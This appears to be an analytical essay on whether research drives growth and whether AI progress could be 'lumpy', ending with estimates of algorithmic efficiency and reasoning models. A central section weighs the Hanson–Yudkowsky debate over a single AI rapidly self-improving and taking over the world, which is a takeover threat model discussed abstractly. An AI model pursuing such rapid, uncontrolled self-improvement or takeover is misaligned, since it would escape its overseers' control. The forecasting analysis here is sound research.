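With growth of 1.8% and a discount rate of 5%, the benefit of research is 36% of a year's GDP. Research spending is 2.7% of GDP, so each dollar spent returns about $13.

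Assuming that research causes all growth greatly overstates its contribution. Jones and Summers show how to correct for this by multiplying the ratio by research's share of growth. They also account for delays and for the cost of building new ideas into machines. The first three rows below are their results, and the last two apply the formula to smaller shares of growth.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
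| --- | --- |
| Research causes all growth immediately | $13.30 |
| Research causes all growth after an average delay of 6.5 years | $9.60 |
| Research causes all growth, but only with capital deepening, which counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Research causes a fifth of growth immediately | $2.70 |
| Basic research causes 5% to 10% of growth after 20 years, and costs 0.5% of GDP | $1.30 to $2.70 |

Research costs so little that it can account for only a fifth of growth and still return more than twice its cost. Basic research also pays for itself at the low end of the range, even with a twenty-year delay. These calculations leave out most gains in health and any benefits to other countries, which would raise the return. Jones and Summers consider a return of $5 per dollar a conservative estimate for innovation in general.

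However, these are average returns. Jones and Summers argue that the next project may be about as good as the average one, because even experienced investors struggle to predict which projects will succeed. Open Philanthropy assumes that an extra dollar achieves only 75% as much as the average dollar, and that the gain shrinks over time because today's researchers use up some of the easier ideas. Fieldhouse and Mertens's study of budget changes is better evidence because it measured the effect of additional spending. It still found a high return.

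Even a high return doesn't show that growth would collapse without the research, since growth from other sources might continue.

### Whether someone else would have made the discovery

Newton and Leibniz independently developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently developed the theory of natural selection. Simultaneous invention like this supports Hanson's point that the world would lose little without any one inventor. At a discount rate of 5%, a discovery that permanently raises output by 1% is worth 20% of a year's output today. If another laboratory would have made the same discovery five years later, the first laboratory's contribution is worth only about 4.4% of a year's output.

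The possibility that someone else would have made the same discovery is a serious objection to crediting a scientist, a laboratory or a grant with everything that followed from it. It is a much weaker objection to the view that growth depends on research as a whole, because people often make the same discovery at about the same time once earlier research has made it possible. Mataré and Welker made their transistor independently of Bell Labs, but both groups drew on earlier physics.

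Famous cases of simultaneous discovery may also exaggerate how common it is, because historians notice when two people claim the same discovery but can't easily count the discoveries that only one person was close to making.

Simultaneous invention lowers the return on some research more than it lowers how much growth depends on research. If three teams are likely to find the same thing, paying for a fourth adds little. The parameter λ in Charles Jones's growth model allows for this duplication, but his figures for growth between 1950 and 1993 aren't enough to determine λ's value.

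### Whether firms use public science as open knowledge

Nelson and Arrow argued that governments should support basic research partly because any number of firms can use the results. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) tested whether large companies do use them. They studied publicly traded American companies from 1980 to 2015, including only those that did R&D and held at least one patent. For each company, they measured three products of public science relevant to its work: scientific papers, people with new doctorates, and patents from universities and other public research organisations.

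A new technology can encourage both university and company research, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. Arora and colleagues therefore used changes in agencies' research budgets they could predict from the political make-up of congressional subcommittees. Companies draw on different fields of science, and different agencies fund those fields, so a change in one agency's budget affects some companies more than others.

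An increase in the number of relevant doctoral dissertations had a large effect on company research, while an increase in scientific papers had little. A rise in dissertations of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much a quantity varies, increased companies' patents by about 53% and their scientific papers by about 22%. A rise of one standard deviation in public patents reduced companies' own patents by about 51% and their papers by about 33%. It also reduced their profits, probably because start-ups used the university inventions to compete with them.

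Arora and colleagues conclude that public science affects these companies through trained people and finished inventions, which only one employer or owner can use at a time. If that is right, expanding public science may not lead to the sustained growth that standard models predict, because growth in those models comes from ideas that everyone can use at once.

This weakens Jones's account of how research raises growth, but it isn't evidence that growth could continue without basic research. Doctoral students learn by doing research, so a government that stopped funding research would also lose much of their training. The comparison mainly shows how companies respond to changes in the science closest to their work. It would miss the value of older knowledge that every company already uses.

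The study also measures the R&D of established companies, not growth. A university invention that leads a large company to cancel a project may still raise output if a start-up brings the invention to market. Life-science companies responded more than others to public science, including open knowledge, so evidence from drug development may overstate how directly other industries use scientific papers.

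### Whether research has become less productive

In Charles Jones's model, steady growth requires a growing number of researchers, which implies that each percentage point of growth takes more research than it used to. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) questions that interpretation. It uses a panel of US Census Bureau data, matched to patents, that covers private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Over this period, research spending roughly tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat, roughly as Jones's model predicts.

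Patents per dollar of research, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D spending by 10% typically received about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s, it received about 4.7% more. The pattern was similar when Fort and colleagues counted citations from other firms or looked only at breakthrough patents, so an increase in trivial patents doesn't seem to explain the rise. Earlier economists had found declining patents per researcher, partly because they studied manufacturers or publicly traded firms, which now account for a smaller share of the country's patents.

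The link between patents and growth also held up. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster still had faster growth in sales per worker. The growth that patents didn't explain fell, however. Fort and colleagues found that it was especially low after 2002, even though firms' own patents still predicted growth.

These results make Jones's 65% harder to accept. If firms' research produced as much as before while growth from other causes declined, then something outside research, such as regulation or competition between firms, must matter a good deal. Jones's method would have treated the decline as a sign that ideas had become harder to find.

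But patents cover only some ideas and miss much of what basic research produces. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas may have become harder to find. They also suggest that firms may be gaining less from one another's ideas, which would appear in their data as lower growth unrelated to a firm's own patents. A smaller contribution from public research, such as the one Fieldhouse and Mertens found after 1970, could look the same. Growth may therefore have been lower since 2002 for reasons that have little to do with research, or because firms gained less from research they didn't do themselves.

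## The argument from economic growth to AI progress

Whether one breakthrough could make AI leap ahead depends on lumpiness, Hanson's word for how much progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones. Estimates of how much basic research adds to growth don't settle that question. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Hanson argued that AI progress wouldn't be unusually lumpy. They exchanged blog posts in late 2008 and debated in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges.

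"Foom" was Yudkowsky's name for a "fast, local increase in capability", according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades, and he expected one AI to end up far smarter than anything else. Hanson describes a typical case in a passage that Muehlhauser (2016) reprints in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. A small team with one AI system and very few resources by global standards finds a big innovation in software design and applies it to the AI. Hanson thought such a jump was possible but got too much attention.

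### Hanson's premises

After the 2011 debate, Hanson summarised his side on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*. His main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances.
2. Advances that are more useful or apply more widely are rarer, and they usually need many small supporting advances.
3. Intelligence has an extremely wide scope, because it covers nearly all mental tasks.
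4. Therefore one team is unlikely to find an insight into the design of minds so powerful that its AI goes from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

Hanson left out the advantages that computers have over brains, such as software that can modify itself, because every AI team would have them. A team could use them to pull ahead only if it had an idea that the others lacked.

Hanson's main example for premise 2 was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. But these tools don't seem to have made the team much more productive, even at improving its tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. This one case is consistent with two explanations. Hanson concluded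 that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few key ideas. Yudkowsky blamed weak feedback, since what the team produced did little to increase its ability to produce more.

Hanson returned to premise 3 in his 2016 Overcoming Bias post *How different AGI software*. He compared an AI that could do almost every mental task to a nation, and a program that plays the board game Go to a single product. One invention can transform a product, but a nation combines the work of many firms and so grows more steadily. For example, if an AI's overall ability is its average score on 1,000 unrelated tasks, an idea that doubles its score on one typical task raises the average by only 0.1%.

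This comparison assumes that each advance helps with only a few tasks. A better method of learning might help with all 1,000 at once, and then the breadth of intelligence would make a jump larger, not smaller. In notes from a conversation with Hanson, Open Philanthropy (2016) saw some possibility that a few more advances, each about as significant as recent ones in deep learning (training large networks of simple computing units on data), would be enough for AI to match human intelligence in crucial ways. Hanson's premises imply that such general methods are rare, but not that none remain to be found.

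### Large advances and basic research

Hanson's premises are about the size of advances, not about basic research. Both basic and applied work can produce large or small advances. The examples below come from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) and the larger study it reports on.

| | Small steps | Large step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly basic research | From 1911 to 1986, physicists raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) by about 0.4 degrees a year | In 1987 a new material raised the record from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero |
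| Mostly applied research and development | Shipbuilders made Atlantic liners gradually faster for about eighty years | In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cut the time for a short message from over a week to a few hours |

Much of the evidence about growth is therefore irrelevant here. Mansfield's surveys and the studies that trace patents back to scientific papers concern where advances come from, not how large each one is. Basic research could account for half of growth through thousands of modest papers, and an engineer could find one change that made an AI far better even if basic research accounted for none. Hollander's study of rayon plants is more relevant, because he measured how much minor changes contributed.

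Hanson connected the two questions in 2016. He wrote that most innovation comes from detailed practice and only a small fraction from abstract theory. He suggested that people who expect a local jump may think AI advances will be broader and lumpier because they rest more on mathematics and basic theory. If new theory did tend to produce larger steps, the source of advances would affect how likely a sudden jump is. Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both followed major changes in basic science, but Grace found that eight trends related to basic physics weren't especially prone to jumps overall.

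### How much the largest advances contribute

Whether premise 1 is true depends on how unequal advances are. Economists often describe very unequal quantities with a Pareto distribution, in which the share of advances larger than x is:

(m ÷ x)^a

Here m is the size of the smallest advance, and a lower value of a means more extreme inequality. If a is above 1, the advances larger than x have an average size of x × a ÷ (a − 1). Multiplying the number of advances in the top fraction p by their average size, and dividing by the total, gives their share of all progress:

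p^(1 − 1/a)

For the top 1%, this is 0.01^(1 − 1/a).

| Value of a | Share from the top 10% | Share from the top 1% | Share from the top one in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 32% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 46% | 22% | 5% |
| 1.16 | 73% | 53% | 28% |

When a is 1.5, most progress comes from outside the largest 10% of advances, as Hanson says. When a is 1.16, more than half comes from the largest 1%, so premise 1 is false even though almost every advance is still small.

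The last column matters most for a jump caused by one idea. If a field makes 10,000 advances in fifty years, the largest would equal roughly six months of average progress when a is 2, a little over two years when it is 1.5, and 14 years when it is 1.16.

Data on the value of inventions suggest that a is low. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff, 2000) examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations, including patents, and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of total returns. If those returns followed a Pareto distribution, a would be between about 1.03 and 1.47, and the top 1% would account for 23% to 86% of returns.

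Most of that range contradicts premise 1, at least for inventions important enough to appear in such data. But the returns measure only what owners earned, which can differ greatly from what everyone gained. Patent data also leave out most of the small changes people make at work, and including those would lower the largest inventions' share.

In a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson relied instead on a review in *Science* of how often researchers cite each other's papers. Fields differ in their average number of citations per paper, but dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in most fields. Hanson reasoned that a field with unusually large advances should also have unusually unequal citations. He therefore expected recent machine learning to look much like other fields, though he didn't present separate figures for it.

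A few days later Hanson added the caveat that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of the advance. The best paper in each of two fields might then get 100 times the average number of citations, even if one improved performance by 10% and the other improved it tenfold. Hanson thought this would be surprising, but it is a serious problem for his test, because researchers can cite only papers that exist, and every field has a best one.

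*Lumpiness*, a wiki page about Hanson's use of the term, asks why a sudden jump in AI would need more than the ordinary amount of lumpiness. AI might be lumpy enough for a jump even if it is no lumpier than other fields. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson answered that the most-cited papers receive a relatively small part of all citations. He also gave the example of locomotives, whose best performance rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, with a few larger steps.

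### Jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, looked for jumps directly in 38 measures of past technologies (*Discontinuous progress investigation*, 2015, updated 2020). The group compared each new record with the earlier trend and expressed the difference in years. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

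A jump counted as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and as robust if it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. Twelve of the 38 measures had at least one jump that was both. Ten events caused these jumps, including the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the 1987 superconductor. On average, the jumps supplied 14% of the total progress in a measure.

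That supports premise 1, since 86% of progress came in other ways. The share from jumps is probably even lower for technology in general, because the group chose technologies that looked likely to have jumps. But one in three measures had a jump of a century or more, which is not negligible even in a selected group. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count posted on the forum LessWrong, classes 12 of 50 technologies as big discontinuities. Both counts depend heavily on the researcher's choice of measure and judgement of the trend.

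Whether a technology counts as a jump can depend on the measure. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, a jump worth about 7,000 years of progress, but they weren't clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. The steamship Great Eastern was worth about 400 years of progress in ship size, measured against the usual kind of trend, but it ran at a loss for years. Measures of particular product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for other measures. This fits Hanson's view that broad measures rise more smoothly than narrow ones.

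The group studied only two measures of AI. Chess programs had no jump of ten years' progress or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won a well-known competition in 2012. The earlier image-recognition data covered only two years, so there was little trend to compare AlexNet with.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted fifteen measures whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, the record temperature rose by about 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.4. She describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect fast progress afterward.

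### Chimpanzees, humans and minds that redesign themselves

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) based much of his case on human evolution rather than histories of technology, which he thought were the wrong evidence to use. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans have landed on the Moon. He doubted that size explains much of this gap in ability, because natural selection can change the size of an organ fairly quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if a larger brain had been enough. He attributed most of the gap to better algorithms, meaning better methods of processing information in the brain.

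He also argues that evolution didn't meet sharply diminishing returns. Getting from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as getting from the earlier *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Brains grew over this period even though they use about a fifth of the body's energy. If more thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain could have shrunk and done the same work on less food. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable. Since evolution works by random mutation without foresight, he expects intelligent designers could do much better.

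Yudkowsky also argues that economic history contains nothing like an AI that improves itself. Farming, science and computers made people far more productive, but nobody could use those gains to enlarge or redesign the human brain. An AI could use its discoveries to become better at making discoveries. He compares this to the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer than one.

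Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas pointed out that the relationship between inflation and unemployment had changed when the government's policy changed, because people adjusted their expectations. Yudkowsky thinks past growth rates may likewise not hold for a system that can change its own brain, because they were achieved by people whose brains stayed the same.

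Hanson preferred to rely on patterns that economists had already tested. He thought people too easily find reasons why old rules don't apply to the latest technology, and he wanted new theories tested on familiar cases first. Yudkowsky is right that growth data can't rule out rapid self-improvement, because they contain no examples of it. But the lack of examples also leaves him without data to show that an AI's improvements would be large enough to sustain further improvement.

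In the 2011 post, Hanson listed and answered six reasons Yudkowsky had given for expecting powerful undiscovered insights into the design of minds.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply |
| --- | --- |
| People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others | Brain chemistry or people's choice of partners could explain this without a difference in design |
| Humans make many systematic errors in reasoning | Brains trade accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will make AI more reliable without new insights |
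| Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees | Humans could accumulate knowledge through culture |
| A chimpanzee can't work as a scientist | Many humans can't either, and most animals won't take orders even when they could understand them |
| People invented science, which then helped many fields | Science needed enough people in communication with each other, not new brains |
| Researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on design | They are a small group, and most AI researchers collect small insights |

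His most important reply is about culture. Chimpanzees learn from each other, but humans have language, which lets them pass on knowledge more precisely, and free hands, which give them more use for it. Each generation can therefore add to what the last one knew. On this account, modest changes to the brain had large effects because they let people share what they learned. Hanson also pointed out that the first humans didn't immediately support a larger population, but their numbers could grow faster.

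Yudkowsky accepts that culture explains some of the gap. If beginning to accumulate culture was a one-time gain, AI can't repeat it by having a somewhat better brain. But he doubts that humans have reached the limit of sharing knowledge. A person needs years to teach someone else mathematics, while an AI could copy a skill exactly to thousands of other AIs. He admits that the step from no sharing to a little might still have been a bigger gain than any later one.

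Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes another answer, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so simple changes that would have improved it could go unused for millions of years. AI companies are trying to make useful systems, so they will take any easy improvement as soon as they find it. This makes a sudden leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans less likely, but only to the extent that companies can recognise which improvements matter. Yudkowsky replied that humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either, but their general abilities turned out to be enough for it.

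The human case is only one example, and both explanations fit it. It shows that a modest change in brains can eventually have enormous effects, but not that one insight was responsible or that the effects must come quickly.

### When the last missing part arrives

A sudden gain in AI capability doesn't require a large advance. *Lumpiness* describes two ways that many small insights can add up. Each insight might make an AI a little better, which seems to be what Hanson had in mind. Or most of them might make little visible difference until the last one is found, just as a machine might not run until its last gear is in place.

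Transatlantic flight developed in this way. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909, but it could travel only a few hundred feet. Engineers gradually improved both speed and range. In 1919 an aircraft crossed the Atlantic at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Most of that gain in speed had built up over sixteen years, but it could not shorten an Atlantic crossing until planes could fly far enough.

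The same thing can happen when a job has many steps. Suppose an AI has to complete fifty steps without a mistake, and has the same chance of error, e, at each one. Then:

chance of finishing = (1 − e)^50

| Chance of error at each step | Chance of finishing the job |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 73% |

The error rate halves with each row, so an engineer who tracked errors would see steady improvement, but a customer who needs the job done at least half the time would have no useful product until the fourth row.

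Hanson's explanation of human success also involves a threshold. He wrote that culture brings only minor benefits until it has "enough" support. If small changes to the brain could add up to such a large change in results, small changes to AI might too.

People can sometimes predict a threshold. Grace notes that a missile needs a very high speed to cross an ocean, so anyone following rocket speeds in the 1950s could have predicted a jump in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Christiano argues that people usually build a slightly worse version of an important technology first, and that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. But such warnings are useful only if people measure the right thing, and with AI they may not know which part is missing.

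### A lead, a break in the trend and fast progress

People can draw three conclusions from the premise that most advances are small: no team will get far ahead, AI capability won't break from its trend, and AI won't progress quickly. Each conclusion needs a separate argument.

Hanson was mainly arguing that no team would get far ahead, and his premises support that conclusion fairly well. If a field needs 1,000 equally useful advances and one team keeps ten secret, that team is only about 1% ahead. But its lead also depends on how easily other teams can copy the rest. In 2008 Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead, and only one was whether a design depends on a few crucial choices. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the lead, while large differences in resources widen it. A team with far more computers could therefore get ahead without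 any special insight.

Yudkowsky agreed that sharing matters. Chimpanzees fell behind because they couldn't acquire human genes, whereas countries can copy each other's technology. He thought AI teams might keep their work secret, or build systems too different to exchange improvements. If AI improved fast enough, even a week's lead might be decisive. He also conceded that chess programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which made a world of many similar AIs more plausible to him.

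A threshold could give one team a temporary lead even when every advance is small. The United States tested a nuclear weapon in 1945. The Soviet programme made progress over the next four years but did not test a weapon until 1949.

The argument gives much weaker support to the conclusion that AI capability won't break from its trend. It makes a break caused by one idea less likely, but some past technologies made very large jumps, and crossing a threshold can produce a break without any large idea. Hanson himself expected economic growth to break from its trend, with an economy that doubles in weeks. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, he based this expectation on earlier changes, such as the arrival of farming and industry, which he said had come with little warning.

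The premise gives no evidence about whether AI will progress quickly. In 2018 Hanson wrote that he expected rapid change once AI could replace most human workers, but thought it would spread across the world instead of coming from one system. Christiano's "slow" scenario is also fast by ordinary standards, since he expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

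Hanson used lumpiness to argue that human-level AI was unlikely to arrive soon by surprise. In the 2019 interview he imagined an average wait of 200 years. If human-level AI depended on one discovery that might come at any time, there would be about a 1 in 200 chance of it each year. If it depended on 100 similar discoveries made one after another, the standard deviation of the wait would be only about 20 years, and arrival within five years would be almost impossible. But the number of discoveries affects only the uncertainty around the average. The 200-year average has to be estimated separately, and it would be too long if researchers began making discoveries much faster than before.

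Small advances can compound quickly if there are enough of them. If each one raised a system's performance by 0.1%, a thousand in a year would multiply performance by about 2.7, and ten thousand would multiply it by about 22,000.

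## What AI progress has come from so far

The history of AI since 2012 partially tests Hanson's premise that most progress comes from many small advances. More computation has probably contributed about as much as better methods, and it depends more on money and engineering than on new ideas. A few changes seem to account for most of the gains from better methods. But their benefits arrived over several years, so overall progress looks more gradual than the arrival of the ideas behind it.

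### Computation and better methods

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in a vast amount of text and adjusting it after each error. They measure the computation this takes in arithmetic operations. Performance improves if they use more operations, or if they find methods that achieve more with each one. Researchers combine the two:

effective computation = actual computation × algorithmic efficiency

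A method that reaches the same performance with half the computation doubles efficiency. Researchers can estimate how much computation a developer used, but they usually infer efficiency from the improvement that extra computation doesn't explain. As *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes, economists estimate TFP the same way. The efficiency estimate therefore has the same weakness as Solow's residual. It also includes gains from other sources, such as better training text.

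Earlier evidence came from other kinds of software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 study by Grace, who found that better algorithms for problems such as chess and Go had contributed 50% to 100% as much to progress as better hardware had. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve, as Hanson would expect. Grace warned that her examples probably overstated typical progress, since people pay more attention to problems that are improving quickly.

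For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's prediction error falls as it grows:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. Ho and colleagues assumed that the effective sizes of N and D grew by a fixed percentage each year, and estimated the growth rates that best fitted the data. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

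At that rate, better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computation between 2014 and 2023, while computation itself grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computation accounts for 58% of the progress and algorithms for 42%. A second method, which averages what each factor adds over every possible order of adding them, puts computation's share at 60% to 95%.

The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and Ho and colleagues never observed a gain that large. Developers also tended to adopt new methods and larger computers at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

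### Why newer estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which is faster than Ho and colleagues found. The forecaster Eli Lifland estimated 6.3-fold a year in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho (February 2026), gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

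The last column below shows what each rate implies if computation grows 4.5-fold a year, as Lifland assumes.

| Estimate | Growth in efficiency a year | Algorithms' share of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 42% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 54% |
| Eli Lifland | 6.3× | 55% |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 60% |
| MIRI | 60× | 73% |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues covered only the main stage of training, while most later estimates include some of the adjustments that developers make afterwards. MIRI measured the rate of decline in the computation needed to match an existing level of ability. A company that is catching up can train its model on the output of a stronger one, which saves a lot of computation but doesn't help anyone build the most capable model. The figure of 60 is therefore a poor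 guide to progress at the frontier.

Estimates of efficiency growth can also be far off when they compare only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that happened every month, efficiency would grow 244-million-fold a year. Epoch AI treats this comparison as an obvious outlier.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three sources that put the rate of algorithmic progress at three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another, *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running finished models, not training them. Ho also accepts that he was wrong to assume, in his 2024 estimate, that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Algorithms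 probably account for between two fifths and three fifths of recent progress, but the evidence is too poor to rule out a share outside that range.

Some of what these estimates call algorithmic progress is better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks (standard tests for AI). They found that better text had made training 12 times as efficient since 2019, while better methods had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

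Much of the better text came from collecting more web pages and filtering out the bad ones, which is closer to the gradual improvement Hanson describes than to a breakthrough. But Patel and Han caution that filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think new methods mattered mostly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that doesn't appear in small models.

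### Removing improvements and testing again

None of these estimates shows whether better methods came from a few large ideas or many small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They undid improvements one at a time in a small transformer, the kind of model behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same performance. The improvements included changes to the mathematical functions inside the network, the way it tracks word order, and the procedure for adjusting it after an error.

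Most of these changes had made training less than twice as efficient, and their gains overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all of them with the switch from the older kind of network to a transformer, the total gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

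The researchers then tested whether the gains grew with the amount of computation by training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. An LSTM (long short-term memory), the older type of network, processes text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. A transformer processes all the words in a passage together, and training determines how much weight to give the other words when processing each one. A transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to match an LSTM with fairly poor performance, and 29 times less to match a better one. By contrast, undoing four of the improvements made to transformers since 2017 reduced efficiency by about the same proportion at every size.

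A second change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as the model. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much computation the older advice would have wasted. They then extended all their results to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023.

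| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

If these figures are right, two changes account for 88% of the gain, and premise 1 of Hanson's argument is false for training methods. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Better data could explain the difference, or many small improvements that nobody tested. Even if small improvements explained the whole difference, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the 22,000 on a logarithmic scale.

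The bigger weakness is the extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped short of 10^17 operations, while the table describes models that used about 10^22. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still explained most of the gain when they made the difference in scaling 25% larger or smaller, but that test doesn't address whether the relationship changes at larger sizes. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time learning to train large LSTMs, so the comparison may overstate the transformer's advantage.

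The 352 also compares the transformer with the method it replaced, not with what researchers would have used in 2023 if nobody had invented it, which might have been a better LSTM or another design. And the transformer wasn't wholly new in 2017, since researchers had been adding its central mechanism, attention, to older networks for about three years.

### Why a breakthrough can look gradual

If an idea helps more at larger scales, its benefits can keep growing long after its discovery. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as the old one when it appears, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. If the computation developers use grows 4.1 times each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues cite for notable models, the advantage grows by about 53% a year.

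| Years since the new design | Computation used (first year = 1) | Advantage over the old design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10× |
| 1 | 4 | 15× |
| 3 | 69 | 36× |
| 6 | 4,750 | 128× |

Someone who compared each year's best model with the old design would find rapid, steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had had another idea for six years. They would find no progress if they compared it with the new design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency of recent transformers grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as computation increases, but doesn't grow relative to a standard transformer.

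This makes it harder for a small team with one clever idea to leap ahead, because the team would also need enough computation to benefit from the idea. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case where capability is limited by whichever is scarcer, algorithms or computation. A brilliant new algorithm would then add nothing until someone had enough computation to use it. The team might also fail to recognise the idea's value, since it could look unimpressive in a small test.

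By the same arithmetic, if nobody had found the new design until year six, the first company to use it at full scale would have made a sudden 128-fold gain. Transformers improved gradually partly because they arrived when training runs were small. If a similar idea were found today, several companies would already have enormous amounts of computation to apply to it.

### The arrival of reasoning models

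The Epoch Capabilities Index is a way to look for such a jump. It combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The record score was about 126 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. (Another edition gives 125.8 and 167.) Almost a third of the roughly 40-point gain, 12.7 points, came in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December, which is a seventh of the whole period.

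o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. The timing suggests that a new approach can noticeably speed AI up. But the approach didn't cause all 12.7 points:

- The best model without reasoning training also improved during those six months, from 130.0 to 135.2. That leaves a gap of 7.5 points.
- Reasoning models use more computation for each answer. When Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared two versions of Claude, about half the gain came from training and half from letting the model produce longer chains of reasoning.
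- The gain came in two releases, with o1-mini reaching 136.6 in September and o1 reaching 142.7 in December. OpenAI could have improved other things in between.
- The scores are estimates. The 90% interval for the best model without reasoning training runs from 124 to 137, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller.

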